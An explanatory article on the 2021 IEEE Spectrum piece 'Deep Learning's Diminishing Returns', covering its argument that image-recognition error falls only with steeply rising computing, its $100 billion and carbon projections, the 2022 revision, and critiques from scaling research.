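# "Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns": the 2021 IEEE Spectrum article on the computing cost of AI progress

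## The article, its authors and the terms it uses

*Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* is an article by Neil Thompson, Kristjan Greenewald, Keeheon Lee and Gabriel Manso about the computing cost of progress in artificial intelligence (AI). IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the engineering association IEEE, published it online on 24 September 2021 and in print that October. It focuses on deep learning, the method behind most of today's AI, in which a computer program learns a task from examples instead of following rules that people wrote.

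The four authors argue that deep learning improves largely by using more computing, and that each further gain takes far more computing than the last. In image recognition, their main example, they found that computing had grown with at least the ninth power of the improvement in performance, so halving a system's errors takes more than 500 times the computing. They estimated that, on that trend, a system that mislabels only 5 percent of its test images would cost $100 billion to train. They did not expect anyone to pay this. They expected researchers either to find more efficient methods or to give up on the hardest problems, in which case progress would slow. The article is a popular account of a longer technical paper by the same four, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, which they posted as a preprint (a paper that its authors make public before any journal accepts it) in July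 2020.

### Networks, training and error

A neural network is a computer model that turns one set of numbers into another. In a network that recognises images, the inputs are pixel values and the outputs are probabilities, such as 80 percent for "dog" and 15 percent for "wolf". Layers of simple units, loosely modelled on the neurons in a brain, connect the inputs to the outputs. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes a number on to the next layer. A "deep" network has many layers. The weights make up most of the network's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

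Training begins with random parameters, so the network's outputs are useless at first. The training program feeds it examples, compares its outputs with the correct answers, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the outputs better. It repeats this many times with more examples. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent. After training, people can run the network on new images. Training and running are separate costs, and the article is mostly about training. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that running a widely used model costs more than training it.

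ImageNet is a large set of labelled photographs that researchers use to test image-recognition systems. In the yearly competition built on it, systems had to sort more than a million images into 1,000 categories. The error rate in the article is the share of test images for which a system's first guess is wrong. Other accounts often use the competition's more lenient measure, which allows five guesses per image. *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, in the same issue of IEEE Spectrum, reports that many contenders had reached an error rate of 5 percent by 2017, whereas Thompson and colleagues treat 5 percent as a distant and extremely expensive goal. They can both be right because they use different measures. On the first guess alone, the best systems of 2020 still got about 11.5 percent wrong.

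Computing is measured in operations. An operation is one floating-point calculation, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Few research papers report it, so Thompson and colleagues often estimate it by multiplying the number of processors by their speed and running time. They call this product the hardware burden. Two examples from the 2020 preprint show the growth in training compute. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that made deep learning famous in 2012, trained on two graphics chips for five to six days. Noisy Student, a leading system of 2019, trained on about 1,000 of Google's specialised AI chips for six days. The totals are roughly 11 and 6,000 chip-days, without accounting for the newer chips being faster.

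Noisy Student is also the article's example of an overparameterized model, one with more parameters than training examples. It has 480 million parameters, and its makers trained it on 1.2 million labelled images, or one image for every 400 parameters. Fitting such a model is like solving an algebra problem with more unknowns than equations, which has no single solution. In older statistics, this would usually lead to overfitting, where a model learns the accidents of its training data along with the general pattern and then does badly on new data. Deep learning mostly avoids this because starting from random values and adjusting them step by step tends to produce parameters that also work on new images, especially if training stops early enough.

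In the article, the authors say the procedure is "proven" to make models generalise well. They are more careful in the preprint, where they describe the relationship between performance, model complexity and computing as "still not well understood theoretically". Their argument only requires that very large models work in practice and that they need more computing, since a network with more parameters needs more operations for every example it learns from.

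### From Rosenblatt's perceptron to graphics chips

The shortage of computing is as old as neural networks, and the authors open the article with that history. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, designed the first artificial neural network. The machine that came of it, the perceptron, had 400 light sensors that fed about 1,000 artificial neurons and produced a single output. Rosenblatt saw the difficulty early. As the number of connections grows, he wrote, "the burden on a conventional digital computer soon becomes excessive". (The article places this remark in his inaugural paper; the preprint dates it to 1960.)

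In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert explained what such simple networks could not do. One example was the "exclusive or", a rule that holds when exactly one of two conditions is true. They also mentioned that deeper networks, with longer chains of units between input and output, could get around the problem. Most academic researchers dropped the subject anyway. Thompson and colleagues attribute this to a lack of computing power, which is probably too simple an explanation. According to the magazine's companion piece on the history of AI, government funding dried up after early promises led to disappointment, and even later, when computers had become fast and cheap, neural networks lacked data until the web supplied it.

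By the late 2000s, according to the article, Moore's Law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip) and other advances had multiplied the calculations a computer could do in a second roughly 10 million times. The same authors' preprint gives a gain of about 50,000 times "by one measure". The larger figure is 200 times the smaller, and the article doesn't show how it was derived, so it is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate at most. Either gain would be enough to explain why an idea that was hopeless in 1960 became practical fifty years later.

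Chip makers had developed graphics processing units, or GPUs, to draw video game scenes, and researchers found that the same chips were good at the arithmetic of neural networks. Switching to GPUs made training 5 to 15 times faster around 2009 and more than 35 times faster by 2012. That year Alex Krizhevsky, a doctoral student in Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory at the University of Toronto, won the ImageNet competition by a wide margin with AlexNet. Within a year almost every entrant used neural networks.

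Between 2012 and 2019, the computing used by the largest systems grew about tenfold per year. Over seven years, that is another 10-million-fold increase, as much as the article credits to half a century of better hardware. Chips improved far more slowly, so developers got most of the increase by buying more of them and running them for longer, which raises the cost about as fast as the computing. Thompson told Synced, an AI news site, in 2020 that software's demand for computing had always grown, but for decades only in step with the hardware, so the economic and environmental burden hardly changed. With deep learning after 2012, demand outgrew the hardware and the burden rose.

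### Three versions of the argument

Thompson told Synced that he began the study after hearing talks by big companies whose deep-learning models were outgrowing even their very large computing resources. For the preprint of July 2020, the four authors went through 1,058 research papers in five areas: image classification, object detection, question answering, machine translation, and named-entity recognition (picking out the names of people, places and organisations in a text). In September the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a research centre, published a short summary under the same title, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020). The initiative and South Korea's National Research Foundation funded the work.

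The article followed a year later in "The Great AI Reckoning", an IEEE Spectrum special report about whether AI was nearing its limits after a decade of success. Other pieces covered the odd ways AI systems fail and robots that forget an old task when they learn a new one. Thompson and his co-authors wrote the piece on computing. They discussed only image classification in detail and left out most of the statistics, but the main numbers are the same as in the preprint.

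In July 2022 they posted a second version of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, which covered 1,527 papers and a wider range of tasks, including speech recognition and face detection. CoCa, a newer image-recognition system, replaced Noisy Student as the example of overparameterization. They now estimated that computing for ImageNet grows with about the twelfth power of performance instead of the ninth, but their conclusion stayed the same. They also added a long comparison with other research on scaling, the study of how performance changes as models and computing grow. In an Alignment Forum discussion of the paper, a commenter said they had attacked the first version for ignoring a dozen earlier papers on scaling, and granted that the research was at least acknowledged in the second.

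It is less clear whether the paper was ever peer reviewed. One bibliographic listing places it in the ninth Computing within Limits workshop, a meeting of researchers concerned with the ecological limits of computing, held on 14 and 15 June 2023. Paperguide's listing for Thompson, Greenewald and Lee (2023), *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, gives the same year but no journal. RIPE Labs' *Computing within limits 2023*, a participant's report on the workshop, does not mention the paper, but this is weak evidence because the participant covered only a few favourite talks. The paper was probably published at the workshop, since its subject fits and the years agree, but this is unconfirmed.

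### The four authors

When the preprint came out, Thompson, the first author, was a research scientist at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and a visiting professor at Harvard's Laboratory for Innovation Science. Lee was an assistant professor at Yonsei University in Seoul with a background in management, data science and scientometrics. Scientometrics is the statistical study of scientific publications, so it suited a project that draws its data from a thousand papers. Manso was still an undergraduate in software engineering at the University of Brasília and worked at MIT as a research assistant. The Computing Community Consortium (2024), an American body that promotes computing research, summarised a talk on the computational limits of deep learning that Manso later gave as a first-year doctoral student at MIT.

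When the article appeared, Greenewald was an IBM research scientist at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which the company and the university run together. On its *Who we are* page, the lab now uses the name MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab. His field is the theory of machine learning, particularly methods with mathematical guarantees that make AI more trustworthy and robust. Around the time of the article, he was working with Justin Solomon of MIT and Mikhail Yurochkin on a way to fuse several specialised models into a more versatile one, a project that appears in the lab's *2021 2022 Annual Report* (2022). They used optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another. IBM now lists him as a senior research scientist and manager for statistical methods for large language models, the kind of AI system that reads and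 writes text.

Some of Greenewald's later work is directly about saving computation. *Activated LoRA* (Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation wasted when one language model has to do several specialised jobs. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a popular way to specialise a model with little computation. Developers leave the model's parameters unchanged and train a small set of corrections to them, called an adapter. A language model also stores intermediate results for all the text it has processed, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. An ordinary adapter can't use those results, so each time the system switches to one in the middle of a conversation, it has to process the whole conversation again. Activated LoRA applies the corrections only to text that comes after the switch, so the stored results stay valid.

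The saving grows with the length of the text. Suppose the model has already processed 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the adapter adds 100 new ones. The work before the first word of the answer grows with the product of the two numbers (1 million) under the new method, and with the square of their sum (about 102 million) under ordinary LoRA. These formulas leave out constant factors, so the ratio of about 100 is only a rough guide. In the team's timing tests, an adapter that checked another model's answer ran up to 35 times faster, with no loss of accuracy on their benchmarks. The whole process sped up less, because writing the original answer took as long as before.

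Greenewald also helped develop a method that MIT News described in *A smarter way for large language models to think about hard problems* in December 2025. Language models often do better on hard questions if they try several lines of reasoning and keep the most promising, but the usual systems use the same amount of computation on every question. In this method, a second model scores the partial answers as they develop, and the system drops or adds attempts based on the scores. The scoring models' estimates were overconfident and would have made the system stop too early, so the team first had to correct them. On mathematical problems, the method needed as little as half the computation for similar accuracy.

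Both methods make models cheaper to run, but neither does much to reduce the cost of training a better model, which was the article's concern. In 2021 Greenewald and his co-authors had objected that most techniques for making networks cheaper to use leave training too expensive. There is little reason, then, to read his later papers as an answer to the article or a change of mind about it. His only remark in the MIT News report is about the method. He said its beauty is that the adaptation "happens on the fly". It was Thompson who spoke to the press about the limits of computing, and Greenewald's views on that question are public only in the texts he signed with the other three.

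## Why lower error takes so much more computing

Thompson and his co-authors write that, in theory, computing must grow with at least the fourth power of the improvement in performance. When they measured progress in image recognition, they found that computing had grown with the ninth power, and this figure is better supported than the theoretical one.

### The fourth power

A model's estimates get more accurate as it sees more examples, but slowly. Opinion polls improve in a similar way, since halving the margin of error takes four times as many respondents, such as 4,000 instead of 1,000. Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well a program can learn from a limited number of examples, has a similar rule. The root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared gap between predictions and truth) falls at best in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training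 examples. Making this error k times smaller therefore takes at least k² times as many examples.

The model also has to grow. For a network to stay overparameterized, its parameters must increase along with its examples, so k² times the data requires k² times the parameters. Every example has to pass through the whole network, so the computing needed for training is roughly proportional to parameters times examples, and it grows by k² × k², or k⁴. Halving the error would take 16 times the computing, and Thompson and colleagues point out in the article that a tenfold improvement would take at least 10,000 times.

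### What flexibility costs

The article uses a medical example to show why flexible models need more data and computing. Suppose that 100 details in an X-ray determine whether a patient has cancer, but nobody knows which 100. Radiologists can pick the details they think matter, which gives a small model that needs little computing but stops improving if they missed something. Or they can feed in every candidate detail and let the system find the useful ones, which takes far more data and computing.

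Thompson and colleagues quantified this in the preprint using artificial data in which only 10 of 1,000 variables affected the outcome. They fitted four linear models to the data and averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions. The "oracle" model used the right 10 variables, and the "expert" model used nine right ones and one wrong one. The "flexible" model used all 1,000. The "regularized" model also used all 1,000, but was fitted with the lasso, a method that penalises weights and so sets many of them to zero. They used the regularized model to represent deep learning because training a network step by step has a similar restraining effect.

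To reach the same accuracy, the oracle needed 15 observations, the flexible model needed 1,500, and the flexible model with regularization needed 175. The expert model improved quickly at first but then stopped improving, because no amount of data could make up for the missing variable, and the regularized model overtook it.

Regularization reduces the data required much more than the computing, because the model still has all 1,000 parameters. Multiplying parameters by examples gives 175,000 units of computing for the regularized model and 150 for the oracle. The regularized model therefore uses more than 1,000 times as much computing to reach the same accuracy, with only about 12 times as much data.

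The simulation doesn't test the fourth power, though, because it keeps the number of parameters at 1,000. With a model of fixed size, the same rule gives only a k² increase in computing. The fourth power applies only if the model grows in proportion to its data.

### The ninth power

Thompson and colleagues searched their 1,058 papers for models whose accuracy and computing they could both establish, but few papers reported enough information. The ImageNet result is based on 51 models. Computing here means the number of operations for one pass through the network, not for all of training. Where a paper gave only the size of the network, the researchers estimated the number of operations from that.

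The researchers plotted error against computing on logarithmic axes, where a power law appears as a straight line. If computing grows as performance to the power α, the line's slope is −1/α. The slope was −0.11, so α is about 9. Error fell by about 22 percent with each tenfold increase in computing, and halving the error took 2⁹, or 512, times the computing.

The 95 percent confidence interval for the exponent runs from 7 to 13.9. Halving the error therefore takes between 128 and about 15,000 times as much computing. Computing explained 43 percent of the variance in performance between models, and other factors accounted for the rest.

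The article's comparison of two systems gives a similar result. By 2018, an image-recognition model called NASNet-A had halved AlexNet's error rate using more than 1,000 times as much computing, so computing rose with roughly the tenth power of the improvement. Thompson and colleagues attribute only a sixfold gain to better hardware. The remaining factor of about 170 came from using more processors or running them longer.

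The estimates for the other tasks used the hardware burden, and the exponents for object detection, named-entity recognition and English-to-French translation were all near 50. Taken literally, that means halving the error would take about a quadrillion times as much computing. These figures deserve little trust because they rest on 13 to 33 models each and on slopes that round to 0.02, which could mean an exponent anywhere from about 40 to 67.

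### The 2022 revision

The revision uses better data, with 80 ImageNet models and a count of the operations for all of training, including any earlier training on other data. The exponent rose to 12.5 in the text and 12.1 in the table of results, which differ only because the slope was rounded. Computing now explained 71 percent of the variance, and Thompson and colleagues estimated that halving the error would take more than 5,000 times as much computing.

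| Task and measure | Exponent, 2020 preprint | Exponent, 2022 revision (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, operations | 9 | 12.1 (10.6–14.1) |
| ImageNet, hardware burden | about 14 | 10.8 (9.5–12.3) |
| Object detection | about 50 | 16.0 (13.0–21.3) |
| Question answering | 7.7 | 10.5 (8.3–14.3) |
| Named-entity recognition | about 50 | 37.2 (20.4–200) |
| Translation | about 50 | no reliable estimate |

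The ImageNet estimates are compatible, since their intervals overlap. The fuller count of operations probably did not raise the exponent, because a comparison based on operations per pass gave 12.2 for the field. Estimates outside ImageNet changed a great deal. The exponent for object detection fell from about 50 to 16, which suggests that the first estimate was mostly noise. Even so, every exponent that could be estimated in the revision is well above 4.

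Newer models use both more computing and better methods, and a simple regression attributes the gains from both to computing. The revised paper therefore includes the year of publication as a second variable. It found that three years of better methods reduced error as much as a tenfold increase in computing, the same figure as in the preprint. This correction raised the exponent for computing from 12.1 to 15.5, which means that halving the error with the same methods would take more than 40,000 times the computing. On the same regression, better methods with no extra computing would halve the error in about 14 years.

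An alternative curve, in which computing grows exponentially with performance, would be far worse than any power law. It fitted the ImageNet data somewhat less well in both versions, but the analysis could not rule it out for the other tasks.

### Is the fourth power really a minimum?

According to the article, "theory tells us" that computing must scale with at least the fourth power of the improvement in performance. This is too strong for classification, where the 1/√n rule is a worst-case result. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) explains that 1/√n is the best rate a method can guarantee for every possible source of data at once, provided the family of classifiers isn't too complex. The rate applies to the excess error, which is the error beyond that of the best classifier in the family. A real task has only one source of data, and its excess error may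 fall much faster. The paper proves that the best achievable rate can be exponential, nearly exponential, somewhat faster than 1/√n or arbitrarily slow, depending on the family of classifiers. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) had already shown that when some classifier in the family can get essentially everything right, the possible rates are exponential, 1/n or arbitrarily slow.

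*Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (Audibert and Tsybakov, 2007) shows that excess error can fall faster than 1/n if few examples lie close to the border between two classes. Without that assumption, and with many input variables, it can fall far more slowly than 1/√n. For ten variables and a relationship between inputs and labels that is not very smooth, one of the standard worst-case formulas in the paper gives a rate of n to the power −1/12, so halving the excess error would take 4,096 times the data.

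The derivation is also about root mean squared error, whereas the ImageNet results are error rates. In a footnote to the preprint, Thompson and colleagues defend applying the result to error rates by noting that the error rate can be related to mean squared error. But root mean squared error falls as 1/√n, so mean squared error, which is its square, can fall as 1/n. If the error rate behaves like that, a k-fold improvement needs only k times the data, and the supposed minimum increase in computing drops from k⁴ to k². In the revision, they extend the rule to any smooth measure of error averaged over examples, but the error rate isn't smooth because each answer is either right or wrong.

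The overparameterization step is sounder, even for language models, which don't fit its premise that a model has more parameters than data points. Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind presented in 2022, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, about 20 for every parameter, whereas Noisy Student had 400 parameters for every image. But the step from k² to k⁴ depends on how fast the parameters grow with the data, not on which number is larger. Doubling both quadruples the computing in either case.

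Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) tested whether models need to grow that fast in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, using about 50 years of processor time at the Chinese company Baidu. They trained networks on increasingly large portions of a data set and looked for the best model size at each step. In most of their language models, the best size grew roughly with the 0.7th power of the amount of data. If error falls as 1/√n, where n is the amount of data, the computing needed then grows with the 3.4th power of the improvement instead of the 4th, a modest reduction.

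Their learning curves, on the other hand, were mostly much flatter than 1/√n. Across translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, error usually fell with the data to a power between −0.07 and −0.35, where the theory has −0.5. For models predicting the next word it was about −0.066. Together with the growth in model size, this implies that computing rises with about the 26th power of the improvement. (The improvement here is in loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, and part of that loss is unavoidable because text is never fully predictable. Halving it may not be possible at all.)

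Nobody has a good general explanation for these exponents. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) gives a very simple, admittedly unrealistic model of deep learning in which the exponent depends on how common and rare items are distributed in the data. The exponent also depends on how errors are counted. On ImageNet, Hestness and his co-authors found an exponent of −0.309 when the network had one guess and −0.488, close to the theoretical value, when it had five.

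So the fourth power is a useful rule of thumb, not a law. This hardly affects the article's warning, which is based on the measurements, but it weakens the article's one hopeful inference, that the gap between the fourth power and the ninth may leave room for undiscovered improvements in algorithms. There may well be room, but we can't tell how much from the gap.

### One model or the whole field

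The commenter who attacked the preprint for ignoring earlier research on scaling was Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI. In that research, researchers ran controlled experiments, training the same kind of network at many sizes. Branwen objected that the preprint instead used scattered results collected from the literature. The criticism fairly describes the 2020 version, whose 97 references do not include the Baidu study, for example.

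Controlled experiments can give very different estimates of how much more computing a lower error takes. In the Baidu study, the first-guess error on ImageNet was proportional to the amount of training data raised to the power −0.309, while the best model size grew with the data to the power 0.573. If training computation is proportional to parameters times examples, it grows with about the fifth power of the factor by which error is reduced. Halving the error would then take about 34 times the computing, rather than 512 or 5,000 times.

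In the revision, Thompson and colleagues reply that such experiments measure the wrong thing. They distinguish "scaling up", in which the best systems improve with more computing, from "scaling down", in which researchers shrink a good model and its performance falls. A system that became useless after losing a single operation would appear to scale very well, because a tiny change in computing would change its performance enormously, but it would only be fragile.

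The authors' real example is the NASNet family, with an exponent of 5.3. If that trend continued, a NASNet with as much computing as one of the largest vision models should have had an error rate of 6.85 percent, more than two percentage points below that of the best system of the time. No such NASNet had appeared, and the authors think this strongly suggests that the trend doesn't hold for larger models. They put more weight on EfficientNet, a family that stayed near the best available performance at every size. Its exponent was 12.3, almost the same as the exponent for the whole field.

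The EfficientNet result is good evidence for their position. The NASNet argument is weaker because it depends on how a model that nobody seems to have built would have performed. The charge of fragility doesn't fit Hestness and colleagues very well, as they searched for the best model at each data set size rather than simply cutting down a large one. Still, their networks were trained on at most 62 percent of ImageNet's images, and they expected learning curves to flatten eventually, since wrong labels and ambiguous cases leave some errors that no amount of training removes. A fifth-power relationship measured at higher error rates may therefore not hold for the most accurate models.

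The field-wide estimate has a weakness too, because nobody controlled what changed from one model to the next. The theory assumes that data grow along with the model, but ImageNet's labelled training set stayed at about 1.2 million images. Developers had to get their gains from larger networks, longer training or additional data from elsewhere, which is probably one reason the measured exponent is so high. The field-wide figure is still the better one for the article's purpose, which was to estimate what a 5 percent error rate would cost if the field carried on as before. It is a poor basis for predicting what would happen if developers changed their methods, for instance by collecting far more data.

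### Do better methods change the exponent?

In language models, the gains in efficiency from better algorithms depend heavily on scale, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). This contradicts the finding that three years of better methods equal a tenfold increase in computing, which rests on the assumption of the same gain for small and large models. Developers who kept increasing their computing at the frontier gained a factor in the tens of thousands from better algorithms, whereas those with smaller models gained about as much from better algorithms as from better hardware. Two changes whose benefits grew with scale were a better balance between model size and data and the move to the transformer, the network design behind current language models.

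A gain that grows with computing changes the exponent itself. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) interprets the 2025 results this way. In the article's terms, the ninth power could become an eighth or a seventh, and the saving would grow with each further reduction in error. The Baidu researchers looked for such a change in 2017 and did not find one. Better designs lowered the whole error curve but did not make it steeper.

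In the preprint, Thompson and colleagues guessed that algorithmic progress might help less at the cutting edge than behind it. For language models, the opposite seems to be true. They also guessed that better algorithms might themselves require more computing, and this has held up well. It makes their warning more serious, because if the gains appear mainly at large scale, a limit on computing would also slow the algorithmic progress that was supposed to compensate for it.

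*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows the difference with two formulas. The usual one is C = A × T, where C is the capability of AI systems, A the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute, so doubling A doubles C however little computing there is. An extreme alternative is C = min(A, T) × T, in which better algorithms have no effect until there is enough computing to exploit them. The paper also suggests that researchers may have produced methods suited to large scale because computing was growing. If so, a shortage of computing might lead them to develop methods that work at small scale, and progress would slow less than the second formula implies.

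## The projected cost and carbon emissions

Thompson and colleagues arrived at their $100 billion estimate by extending the ImageNet curve to an error rate of 5 percent. Training a system that accurate would take 10²⁸ operations and emit as much carbon as New York City does in a month. According to the article's chart, the best systems would reach 5 percent by 2025 if errors kept falling at their recent pace.

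### From operations to dollars

Dividing 10²⁸ operations by $100 billion gives 10¹⁷ operations per dollar. The conversion method comes from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019), which estimated the cost of training language-processing systems from hourly chip rental rates. A V100, a graphics chip that many AI developers used at the time, cost $0.74 an hour for customers who accepted interruptions and $2.48 for those who didn't. For a dollar to buy 10¹⁷ operations at those rates, the chip has to perform between 21 trillion and 69 trillion operations per second.

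The projection's price for computing was a little low but realistic, judging by GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI presented in 2020. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) reports that its training took 3.14 × 10²³ operations on V100 chips, each performing 24.6 trillion per second. MIT's August 2020 news article *Shrinking Deep Learning's Carbon Footprint* puts the cost at $4.6 million or more, which works out to at most 7 × 10¹⁶ operations per dollar.

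The projection covers a single training run, and development can cost far more. Strubell and colleagues examined the logs of one of their own projects, which had taken about six months and 4,789 runs. Training one model cost between $52 and $175 at cloud prices, and the whole project cost between $103,000 and $350,000. Developers of very large models can't afford thousands of full-size runs and probably do most of their experiments on a smaller scale, so their total development cost would be a much lower multiple of the cost of one run.

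The projection also assumes that computing doesn't get cheaper. In the 2022 revision, Thompson and colleagues report that Google's AI chips delivered about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar in 2019 as in 2017. At that pace, better hardware would take about 23 years to cut the cost of a training run from $100 billion to $1 billion.

### The exponent behind the $100 billion

The article explains the rising cost by saying that computing grows with the ninth power of the improvement in performance, but this rule does not lead to the $100 billion figure. The best systems had an error rate of 11.5 percent when the preprint came out, so reaching 5 percent meant reducing it by a factor of 2.3. Under the ninth-power rule, that would take about 1,800 times as much computing. In the preprint, however, Thompson and colleagues say that this reduction would take 10⁵ times as much.

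The larger number fits a different exponent. In their supplement, the slope for ImageNet is −0.07 when they measure computing by hardware burden, which means roughly the 14th power, and 2.3¹⁴ is about 116,000. They don't say they used this exponent for the projection, but given the arithmetic, they almost certainly did. They also had good reason to, because the ninth power describes the operations in one pass through a network, while the cost of training includes all of the passes.

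The projection for a 1 percent error rate supports this reading. Synced reported the preprint's estimate as more than $100 quintillion (10²⁰), a billion times the cost of reaching 5 percent. A fivefold improvement multiplies computing by about 6 billion if computing grows with the 14th power of the improvement, but only by about 2 million if it grows with the ninth.

"500 times the computing" and "$100 billion" come from two different estimates, and the second is much weaker. It uses a 14th-power relationship fitted to 13 models, while the first uses a ninth-power relationship fitted to 51. Within one standard error of the 14th-power slope, the exponent ranges from about 11 to 20, so reaching a 5 percent error rate would take between 10,000 and 17 million times the computing. Working backwards from the projection gives a starting point of about 10²³ operations, or $1 million. From there,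 the ninth power would have led to a cost of about $2 billion.

### The 2022 projections

In the revision, the projected cost of reaching a 5 percent error rate fell a hundredfold. Thompson and colleagues made one projection assuming a power law and another assuming an exponential relationship.

| ImageNet target | Version and curve | Operations | Cost | CO₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% error | 2021 article, power law | 10²⁸ | $100 billion | one month of New York City's |
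| 5% error | 2022 revision, power law | 10²⁶ | $1 billion | 10⁸ pounds |
| 5% error | 2022 revision, exponential | 10³⁰ | $100 trillion | 10¹³ pounds |
| 1% error | 2022 revision, power law | 10³³ | $10 quadrillion | 10¹⁶ pounds |
| 1% error | 2022 revision, exponential | 10⁹² | 10⁷⁵ dollars | 10⁷⁴ pounds |

The projected cost fell because the best system now had an error rate of 9 percent, which made the step to 5 percent smaller, and because the hardware-burden exponent had dropped from about 14 to 10.8. Computing didn't get cheaper in the power-law projection, where the price is still about 10¹⁷ operations per dollar. With the old exponent, starting from 9 percent would have reduced the required increase in computing from about 116,000 times to 3,700 times. The new exponent reduces it further, to the published figure of 567 times.

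On the revised curve, the starting error rate of 9 percent takes about 10²³ operations to reach, the same power of ten that the preprint's numbers imply for its starting rate of 11.5 percent. On the preprint's trend, going from 11.5 to 9 percent should have taken about 30 times more computing. The difference is probably due partly to better methods and partly to better data, as the new hardware-burden estimate used 104 models instead of 13.

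With an exponent between 9.5 and 12.3, reducing the error rate from 9 to 5 percent could take about 270 to 1,400 times as much computing. The choice of curve matters far more: the authors consider the two fits "roughly equivalent", yet one gives a cost of $1 billion and the other $100 trillion, about as much as the world economy produces in a year. For a 1 percent error rate, the exponential curve requires more operations than there are atoms in the observable universe.

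### How much precision the argument needs

Thompson and colleagues anticipate the objection that they are extrapolating too far. They concede that their predictions are imprecise, but argue that the projected figures are so large that even rough estimates show the trend is unsustainable. They intend the projections to show how much more efficient the field would need to become, not to forecast actual spending.

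"Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns" also describes cases where cost was already affecting decisions. DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, had spent an estimated $35 million training a system to play the board game Go. When its researchers built another system for the video game StarCraft II, they chose not to try several designs for an important component because training was too expensive. OpenAI found a mistake in its implementation of GPT-3 but left it in because retraining wasn't feasible. A large European supermarket chain abandoned a system that had markedly improved its sales predictions because its executives thought it would cost too much to train and run.

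The defence works for the 1 percent target, where a hundredfold error doesn't change the conclusion, but not for the 5 percent target. There, the cost is $100 billion in one version and $1 billion in the other. No company would pay $100 billion for a better image classifier, but a large one could pay $1 billion if it saw a reason to, even though it would be a bad investment.

### The carbon estimate

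To estimate emissions, Strubell and colleagues measured how much power the chips and the rest of the computer drew during training. They multiplied this by 1.58 to account for cooling and other overheads in an average data centre, and then by 0.954 pounds of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour, the average for US electricity.

New York City emits very roughly 50 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, or about 4 million tonnes (9 billion pounds) a month. The article's projection thus implies about 10¹⁸ operations per pound of CO₂. The revision's power-law projection for 5 percent implies the same rate, although the revision used updated carbon factors. Patterson and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3 emitted 552 tonnes, which is about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ operations per pound. At that rate, 10²⁸ operations would emit as much as New York does in four months. By the standards of 2020, then, the projection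 did not exaggerate emissions per operation, and any exaggeration came from the number of operations.

Patterson and colleagues did find a large error in the 2019 study's estimate of energy use. Strubell and colleagues had estimated that Google's search for the Evolved Transformer, a translation network that a program designed by trying out many variants, emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of CO₂. They assumed that the program tested each variant on the full-size task, when it used a small substitute. The actual emissions were 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less. Google's efficient data centre explains part of this gap, but even for an average organisation the energy estimate was 18.7 times too high. The study's emissions rate per kilowatt-hour was fine, since it was almost the same as the 0.429 kilograms that Patterson and colleagues use for the US average.

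This correction doesn't affect the $100 billion figure or its carbon equivalent, but it undermines one of the preprint's examples. Thompson and colleagues wrote that the Evolved Transformer had used more than 2 million GPU hours and cost millions of dollars, which matches the mistaken estimate. They repeated the example in a 2022 paper that cites the Google study elsewhere, adding only a footnote that argues the cost of a search should count as part of the cost of training. But Strubell and colleagues had also estimated that the search would cost $44,000 to $147,000 on Google's own chips.

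For years, people repeated the 626,000-pound figure as the lifetime emissions of five cars. It was an estimate for a search that developers do once and whose result they can reuse, but MIT presented it in 2020 as the emissions from training "a large deep-learning model". The same 2019 study estimated that ordinary training of a large translation model emitted 192 pounds.

A fixed rate of carbon per operation gives only a rough estimate of emissions. Among the five large language models that Patterson and colleagues compared, emissions per operation differed by a factor of about five, mainly because of the chips and the local electricity supply. In their example of good practice, a better network, specialised chips, an efficient data centre and cleaner power together reduced the emissions of one training task 57-fold. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine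 Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, estimated that reductions of up to 1,000-fold were possible, and predicted that total emissions from training would fall if the whole field adopted such practices. They also warned that outsiders' estimates had been wrong by factors of 100 to 100,000. Most of these researchers worked at Google, so they had an interest in the matter, but they also had measurements that nobody outside could make.

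Gwern Branwen objected to counting training emissions at all. He argued that training doesn't itself emit CO₂, that the most efficient networks come from research on very large ones, and that networks in use may replace something that emits more, including human labour. The first point is correct only where the electricity is clean, and the estimate for GPT-3 assumes the average American mix. The Evolved Transformer illustrates the second, since using it saved about 48 tonnes in the training of a single later model, 15 times what the search for it had emitted. Branwen gave no figures for the third, which depends on how people use a model rather than on how developers train it. Running models also produces emissions, and Patterson and colleagues cite an estimate by the chip maker Nvidia that it makes up 80 to 90 percent of the computing work in machine learning.

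### ImageNet after 2021

The error rate did not fall to 5 percent in 2025. In May 2026, CodeSOTA's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026) ranked CoCa first with an error rate of 9 percent, the same system and figure as in the 2022 revision. This third-party leaderboard lists only 22 results, so it may omit a better one, but a fall to 5 percent would be hard to overlook.

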